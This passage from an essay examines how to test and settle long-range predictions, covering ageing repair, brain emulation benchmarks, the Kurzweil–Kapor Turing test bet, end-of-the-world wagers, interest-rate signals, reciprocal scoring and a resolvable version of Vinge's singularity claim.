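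The wording of the challenge favoured de Grey, because a plan can deserve debate and still have only a 1% chance of working. The verdict was therefore little evidence of whether anyone could repair ageing. De Grey had published a much better test in 2004. In it, researchers would take healthy mice from a long-lived strain, start treatment at two-thirds of their normal lifespan, and try to treble the time they had left. Mice that normally live for three years would start treatment at two and survive, on average, until five.

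He thought researchers would very probably manage this within ten years if they received about $100 million a year. They did not receive that funding, so a judge would have to set the prediction aside even though they did not succeed.

### A bet on the year 2150

Olshansky also made a bet with the biologist Steven Austad in 2000. Each put $150 into a fund that will go to the winner's heirs in 2150. Austad wins if someone has reached 150 by then with a reasonably sound mind. Both men doubled their stakes in 2016.

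People over 110 now have roughly a 50% risk of dying each year. At that rate, a 110-year-old has about one chance in a trillion of reaching 150, so Olshansky will almost certainly win his bet with Austad unless something slows ageing. If the yearly risk fell to 20%, the chance would be about 1 in 7,500. Austad might then win, because thousands of people will probably have reached 110 in time.

A win for Austad would not prove that anyone had reached escape velocity, because a 150-year-old with a 20% yearly risk of death could expect only about five more years. De Grey thinks the two milestones would nearly coincide. He calculates that if death rates fell by 10% a year indefinitely, the first person to live to 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to live to 150.

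Olshansky's heirs might win the bet before 2150. Anyone who reaches 150 by 2150 must have reached 130 by 2130, so if nobody has reached 130 by then, Austad will have lost.

### What an emulation must reproduce

Brain emulation would avoid brain ageing by replacing the brain with software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to match the brain's outward behaviour, whereas an emulation also has to reproduce the internal causes of that behaviour. Engineers would need an accurate record of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part affects the others, but they would not need to understand how a mind works as a whole.

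How small those parts must be is an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, each of which requires more data and computing than the one before:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Mental functions, brain regions, or the average activity of groups of neurons |
| 4 | Individual neurons and when they fire |
| 5 | Also the voltages, currents and ion channels in different parts of each neuron |
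| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in those parts |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity, and where groups of proteins sit in the cell |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, or their quantum behaviour |

Most experts at a 2007 workshop expected emulation to need level 4, 5 or 6. They assumed that finer details stop mattering at some level, just as a programmer can predict what a program will do without tracking electrons. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. They also adopt Nick Szabo's idea of "falsifiable design", under which anyone who proposes an untested technology should list its uncertain assumptions and suggest experiments to check them. This is a good answer to Estep's problem because critics can attack one assumption at a time.

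The roadmap also sets out a series of success criteria. It is less specific about how to test them, but some tests are fairly obvious.

| Success criterion | What it requires | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2. Parts list, scan and database | A full record of the brain's components | Recheck a sample of the connections |
| 3. Functional emulation | Typical brain activity, such as sleep patterns | Compare with recordings from living brains |
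| 4. Species-generic emulation | The species' full range of behaviour and learning | Give animals and emulations the same tasks |
| 5. Individual emulation | Closer resemblance to one brain than to any other | Look for that individual's memories and habits |
| 6a. Social role | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job | See whether friends can tell it from the original |
| 6b. Mind | Conscious experience | None agreed |
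| 6c. Personal identity | Continuation of the original person | None agreed |

### Worms, flies and mice

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams, called connectomes, for the nematode worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. But nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in young zebrafish and half of the worm's neurons, and they are usually too slow to catch every signal.

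Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay. A 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. It still correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which drive feeding, so the wiring determines some of what the brain does.

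In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video that showed an animation of a glowing brain beside a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and ate. Its chief executive seemed to confirm on social media that the company had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* points out that programmers had built walking and grooming into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched these routines on. The glowing neurons belonged to a separate model of the fly's visual system. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more modest than the publicity, calling the fly "very much a work-in-progress".

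Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that a lifelike walk is weak evidence that a brain has been emulated accurately. They connected the connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated animal walked very much like a fly.

A stricter approach prevents the added parts from performing the brain's functions. In *The cyborg fly* (2026), a fixed model of the fly's whole nervous system controls a series of engineered bodies. The model's reflexes still worked in the new bodies, but coordinated movement needed substitute components that the connectome could command but whose functions it could not perform itself. This result is some distance from meeting the roadmap's criterion 4.

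Criterion 5 would be easy to test in flies. A researcher could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a second, scan their brains, and give the scans to a team that did not know how each fly had been trained. The probability that the emulations of ten flies would all avoid the right smell by luck is about 1 in 1,000. Such a result would show that the scans had captured individual memories, which realistic walking could not show.

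Mouse models are larger but less faithful. In November 2025, scientists announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with about 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The largest piece of mouse cortex densely mapped by then contained only about 120,000 neurons. Most of the simulated wiring must therefore have come from statistical rules rather than from a particular mouse, so the simulation could not have had any one mouse's memories.

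Computing power is no longer the main obstacle to emulating a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a single advanced chip could run the calculations for a simple model of the whole brain, although the model would need several times the memory of one chip. Brain data are much scarcer. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, or about $52 billion if the price fell by the same factor again. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

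### What behaviour can and cannot test

Suppose a company claims to have emulated a particular woman. Current methods of mapping every synapse destroy the brain, so she and the program could not take a test side by side. But before the scan, she could answer several hundred private questions twice, a month apart, and leave both sets of answers sealed. If her two sets matched on 90% of the questions, a faithful emulation's answers should match hers about as often.

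The testers would need to know how well her husband and an ordinary AI model trained on her diaries could each guess the answers. Zanichelli and colleagues use such a diary model as an example of a simulation. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, the model would probably invent an answer, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or say that it did not.

A high score would be good evidence that the program acts as she would have. Researchers would have to examine its internal workings to find out whether it does so for the same reasons. For example, they could check whether silencing a group of simulated neurons causes the same problems as damage to the corresponding neurons in a living brain.

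Neither kind of test can establish that the program is conscious. The woman would have said that she was conscious, so an accurate emulation will say the same whether or not it experiences anything, and its statement is therefore not evidence either way. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that enough apparent success would be persuasive evidence that the same mental states can exist in different materials. That seems right for memory and reasoning, but applying it to experience assumes what the test was supposed to show.

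The philosopher David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue that conscious experience would probably survive the gradual replacement of a brain with chips. Surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, so his behaviour never changes. If his experience gradually faded, he would go on sincerely describing bright colours while seeing almost none. Chalmers finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about his own mind. The argument has some force, but someone who thinks that consciousness depends on the physical hardware can accept that the man would be this wrong. His testimony could not settle the matter, because the chips would make him say the same thing whether or not his experience had faded.

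Shores (2011) hopes that the success or failure of brain emulation will provide data for debates about the mind and the self. If very detailed emulations repeatedly failed to behave like their originals, and engineers could find no errors in the scans, that would count against the view that the brain works like a computer.

The question of identity seems harder to settle with data. Suppose the company runs two copies of the woman's emulation, and both match her sealed answers equally well. They cannot both be the same individual as the original, because they are two individuals and may soon live different lives. Passing the test is therefore not enough to make a program her. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity mattered less than people suppose, because we should care instead about whether our memories and character continue, and they could continue in both copies. Testers can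 check for that kind of continuity by observing behaviour. But they have no experiment that could answer the woman if she asks before the scan whether she will wake up as one of the copies.

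## Settling predictions about a transformed world

A forecast with a clear threshold and a date can still be hard to settle, because the meaning of its words may change before the date arrives. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted (Rapaport 2026, *Has AI Succeeded?*). That prediction could come true because machines had improved, or just because people had started using "thinking" more loosely.

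Bets on these predictions can also give forecasters little reason to be accurate. Olshansky and Austad named their heirs as beneficiaries of their bet on whether anyone will live to 150, but a forecaster who will die before the 2150 deadline loses nothing personally by being wrong. If the prediction is that AI will kill everyone, nobody will be left to judge it or collect the winnings. If AI instead makes everyone enormously rich, the money may matter little to the winner.

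### The Kurzweil and Kapor bet

The best-known attempt to deal with such problems is a 2002 bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people, and tries to tell which is the machine. The $20,000 at stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does (Kapor, 2002, *Bet 1*). The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

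Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body and feelings, and that nobody writes it down, so a machine could not learn it from books. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how intelligence works by scanning the brain. He also thought that a machine without human-level intelligence could not pass a properly designed test by using tricks.

Turing left many details open, including how long the interviews should last. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules that he and Kapor use. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people, called foils, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then meet two conditions:

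- At least two of the three judges say it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

A three-person committee chooses the judges and foils. Kurzweil and Kapor each take one seat and together choose the third member. If either man is unavailable, Long Now tries to appoint a stand-in who shares his views. The rules also define "human" as the word was understood in 2001 and exclude anyone whose intelligence has been enhanced by machine intelligence, including by "the use of an external computer". Read literally, this might exclude most people who use computers at work, so the committee will presumably apply it only to help during the test.

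More seriously, the general rules don't specify how many of a session's three or more trials the computer must pass. If the computer imitated a person perfectly, the judges could only rank the candidates at random. If each judge also called the lowest-ranked candidate the machine, the computer would meet both conditions in 56% of trials. It would then have a 92% chance of passing at least one of three trials, but only an 18% chance of passing all three. The committee's choice of how to combine the trials could therefore decide the bet, so it should make that choice before anyone sees a result.

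### Why the five-minute test does not count

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had judges chat for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time and then choose the human. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online platform. When told to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, GPT-4.5 passed as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time. Without this persona, the rates were 36% and 38%. Judges chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time.

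| | Jones and Bergen | Kurzweil and Kapor |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five minutes for both conversations | Two hours with each candidate |
| Judges | Students and online participants | Three people chosen by the committee |
| Human comparison | One person | Three people |
| Standard | Judges choose the machine at least as often as the person | The machine meets both conditions above |

Even without these differences, the result would not settle the bet, because only a test under the agreed rules counts. In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test, but Kurzweil found it lacking and did not claim to have won the bet. He expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

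Some critics doubt that Jones and Bergen's test was strict enough. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely and set no five-minute limit. Only one participant mistook the machine for the human, but they used GPT-4, an older model. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a perfect imitation should score 50%, not more. A judge who knew that people chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time could pick the other candidate and usually be right.

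Jones and Bergen later ran a 15-minute version with 205 new participants. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that GPT-5 passed as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa-3.1 56%. LLaMa-3.1 had scored the same in the five-minute test, so tripling the time seems to have made little difference, at least with ordinary judges. A two-hour test with a judge who has prepared questions could still be much harder to pass.

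The test also measures how human a machine seems, which isn't what Kurzweil had in mind. Judges tended to choose as human the candidates who made typing errors or didn't know things. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. An AI system that can prove famous theorems would have to hide that ability from the judges to pass. Kurzweil could therefore win with a machine that was good at acting and had learned mostly from text rather than from a brain scan.

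Kurzweil and Kapor's bet on the Turing Test is still open. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters who had answered Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave Kurzweil an 85% chance. In July 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave him 60%. Both figures predate today's models. They also depend on whether someone organises the test properly, because Kapor wins by default if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, even if several could have.

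### Paying before the world ends

A bet on extinction can work if the optimist pays first, because the pessimist can then use the money before the predicted end. Caplan (2017) paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that is not under human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" then.

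If Caplan could otherwise earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 by 2030. The bet is better for him if he thinks he has more than a 65% chance of getting the $200, so it would suit even someone who thought there was a 30% chance of doom. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan. The main difference is that two well-known people had publicly taken sides. But Yudkowsky warned in the comments that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had just lost two large bets while Caplan kept winning his, so he jokingly hoped to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Another reader raised the risk of default. Someone who really expects the world to end has little reason to save money to repay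 the loan.

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) repeated the arrangement with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500 in 2030. With less than four years to run, the bet makes sense for Colburn only if he puts the chance of doom at about 46% or more, on the same assumption about interest. Such bets show only which side of the break-even point each person is on. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the optimist paid €10,000 in return for €20,000 after 2027 and put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, but someone who put it at one in ten could have accepted the same terms.

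Paying in advance is less useful when the predicted change is greater wealth. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and another opponent that American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) lists the stakes as $60,000 from MacAskill's side against $240,000, which implies a 20% chance of such growth. Nobody pays until the bet is settled, and the parties rely on one another's reputations. If MacAskill's side wins, the world will be much richer, and the money may matter less. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because his winnings will go to charities concerned with AI and other catastrophic risks.

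### What interest rates might reveal

We can infer people's expectations from financial markets without waiting for the event. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or to die soon, so borrowers must offer them a higher return.

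A simplified version of the standard formula is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + *a* × growth rate

Here *a* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1%, *a* is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Expected growth of 20% would raise it to 21%. Growth of 2% with a 10% yearly risk of extinction would give 13%. If investors expected ten years of 2% growth followed by twenty years of 20% growth, with no risk of extinction, the average rate over the thirty years would be about 15%.

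In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They said this could mean either that transformative AI was unlikely within that time or that investors were badly underestimating it. Interest rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Forecasting panels have repeatedly underestimated AI, so it would not be very surprising if investors had too.

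The link between growth and saving is also less certain than the formula implies. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". For instance, if people expect AI to produce an expensive treatment for ageing, they might save more to buy it, which would push rates down. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models people competing for wealth because it will give them an advantage once the technology arrives, and this competition raises interest rates well before any breakthrough. A rise in rates could therefore reflect this competition, or simply more government borrowing. Because the formula treats riches and extinction alike, even a clear signal would not show which one investors expected.

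### Rewarding people for predicting one another

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasts that nobody can check. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups, and each person predicts the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work hard and report honestly, each forecaster's best strategy is to work out the right answer too.

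Other outcomes are stable too. In one of their examples, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say 0 without doing any work, or all say 100 million after a quick search. Either way, none of them would gain by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna will always research the question carefully, and expect careful research to lead everyone to the same figure, they have to research it carefully too to match her answer.

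Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked within a month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups and scored them by their errors relative to the third group's average, so lower scores are better.

| What forecasters were rewarded for | Median error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, measured by Brier score | −0.53 |
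| Matching a panel of superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Nothing; the prizes went to people drawn at random | −0.34 |

The first two groups did equally well, and both beat the third. On a second measure that also covered people's uncertainty, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters may hide their beliefs if they expect others to be biased, and may ignore information that only they have. They may also be lazy, or collude with a friend in the other group. Large teams reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it.

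For predictions about a singularity, the greater danger is that the whole panel makes the same mistake, as superforecasters did when they underestimated AI's chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, someone who believed the chance was 30% but expected the panel to answer about 2% would have scored best by answering 2%. The method works when the panel is known to be skilled at the kind of question asked, but nobody has a track record of forecasting singularities.

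### Questions that would change someone's mind

Forecasters can also look for near-term questions whose answers would shift their long-term estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to an economic singularity by 2045. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will run a profitable factory without human managers by 2029 if the singularity is coming, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of such a factory is therefore 28%. If it appears, her estimate for 2045 should rise to 43%, and if it doesn't, it should fall to 11%. A question almost equally likely to come out "yes" in both cases would barely change her estimate, so it wouldn't be worth asking even if it were easy to score.

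In a similar exercise, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if certain hypothetical results occurred. Such questions can show whether two people disagree about what will happen soon or about what it would mean.

However, the result checks only the short-term forecast. If the factory appears in 2029, nobody will yet know whether 43% was the right figure for 2045. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive" and suggest using reciprocal scoring to judge how informative a question is. But reciprocal scoring brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Forecasters should at least write down both conditional estimates beforehand, so that they can't decide after the factory opens that it never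 mattered.

### How wording moves the date

Small changes in a question can move the answer by decades. In its June 2026 report, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available AI system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The same survey also asked about software tasks alone.

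| Milestone | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Superforecasters | 2028 |
| | Experts | 2030 |
| | General public | 2037 |
| Outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 |
| | Experts | 2050, if before 2100 |

The word "every" probably explains much of the gap, because the date depends on the last occupation to qualify. An AI system could surpass strong accountants, lawyers and programmers in 2032 but not meet the criterion until 2050 because it was still worse than strong therapists.

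The words "if before 2100" matter too, because the median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone would be reached this century. A 50% chance of reaching it by 2050, if it is reached this century, is therefore only about a 40% chance overall. The experts' 75% date, under the same condition, was 2065. Drawing a straight line between the two dates puts the overall 50% point at about 2057, so a headline that experts think AI will probably reach the milestone by 2050 would give a date about seven years too early.

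Forecasts for looser or differently worded milestones can be much earlier. In October 2025, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) showed an estimate of 10 May 2029, and forecasters on the site gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The institute's experts gave their milestone only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it would happen this century. The groups may also differ in optimism, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

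It also matters who judges the outcome. The institute's milestone counts as reached when more than half of its panel agrees, so a forecaster must predict the panel's opinion as well as the technology. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises another of the panel's questions, which asked what percentage of panelists would describe progress by 2030 as "rapid". An answer of 30% could come from someone certain that 30% of panelists would choose that word, or from someone who saw a 30% chance that all of them would.

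Bryan Caplan is both a party to and the judge of a bet with Holden Karnofsky that runs to 2044. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan calls his own summary of their disagreement "vague poetry" and replaces it with literal terms about world output. But Karnofsky wins only if Caplan finds it plausible that one of the conditions was met. This lets them ignore misleading official statistics, but it requires Caplan to be honest and still alive when the bet is settled.

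### Rewriting "the human era will be ended"

Vinge predicted that the human era would end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence. To settle this, a judge needs a starting point, a deadline and a definition of "human era". The MacAskill and Moll bet provides a usable starting point. It uses a published series for output per person and measures growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Its population figure includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

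One possible version is: "If American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2050, will AI systems hold final authority over the budget or armed forces of at least five of the world's ten most populous countries ten years later?" The rules could be:

- **Countries:** the ten most populous on 1 January 2027, according to the United Nations.
- **Final authority:** no human has the legal power to reverse the system's decisions, or a human with that power has ordered a reversal and nobody has carried it out within 30 days.
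- **Humans:** biological humans, including those with implants or edited genes, but not uploads.
- **Extinction:** the answer is "yes" if no biological humans are left.
- **Judges:** each side names one, those two choose a third, and all three name successors in advance.
- **No growth:** if output never crosses the threshold, the question is void.

People could bet on the question by having the side that answers "no" pay when growth crosses the threshold and receive twice as much ten years later if it is right. They should tie the repayment to output per person rather than only to inflation. If growth continued at 15% a year, output per person would quadruple in ten years, so even after adjusting for inflation, the doubled stake would be worth half as much as the original relative to people's incomes.

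This version leaves out part of what Vinge may have meant. The answer would still be "no" if ministers kept the power to overrule AI systems but never dared to use it. Superhuman machines might also arrive without rapid growth, in which case the question would be void. But if growth crossed the threshold in 2035 and ministers in at least six of the ten countries could still overrule AI systems in 2045, the judges could declare this version of Vinge's prediction false.
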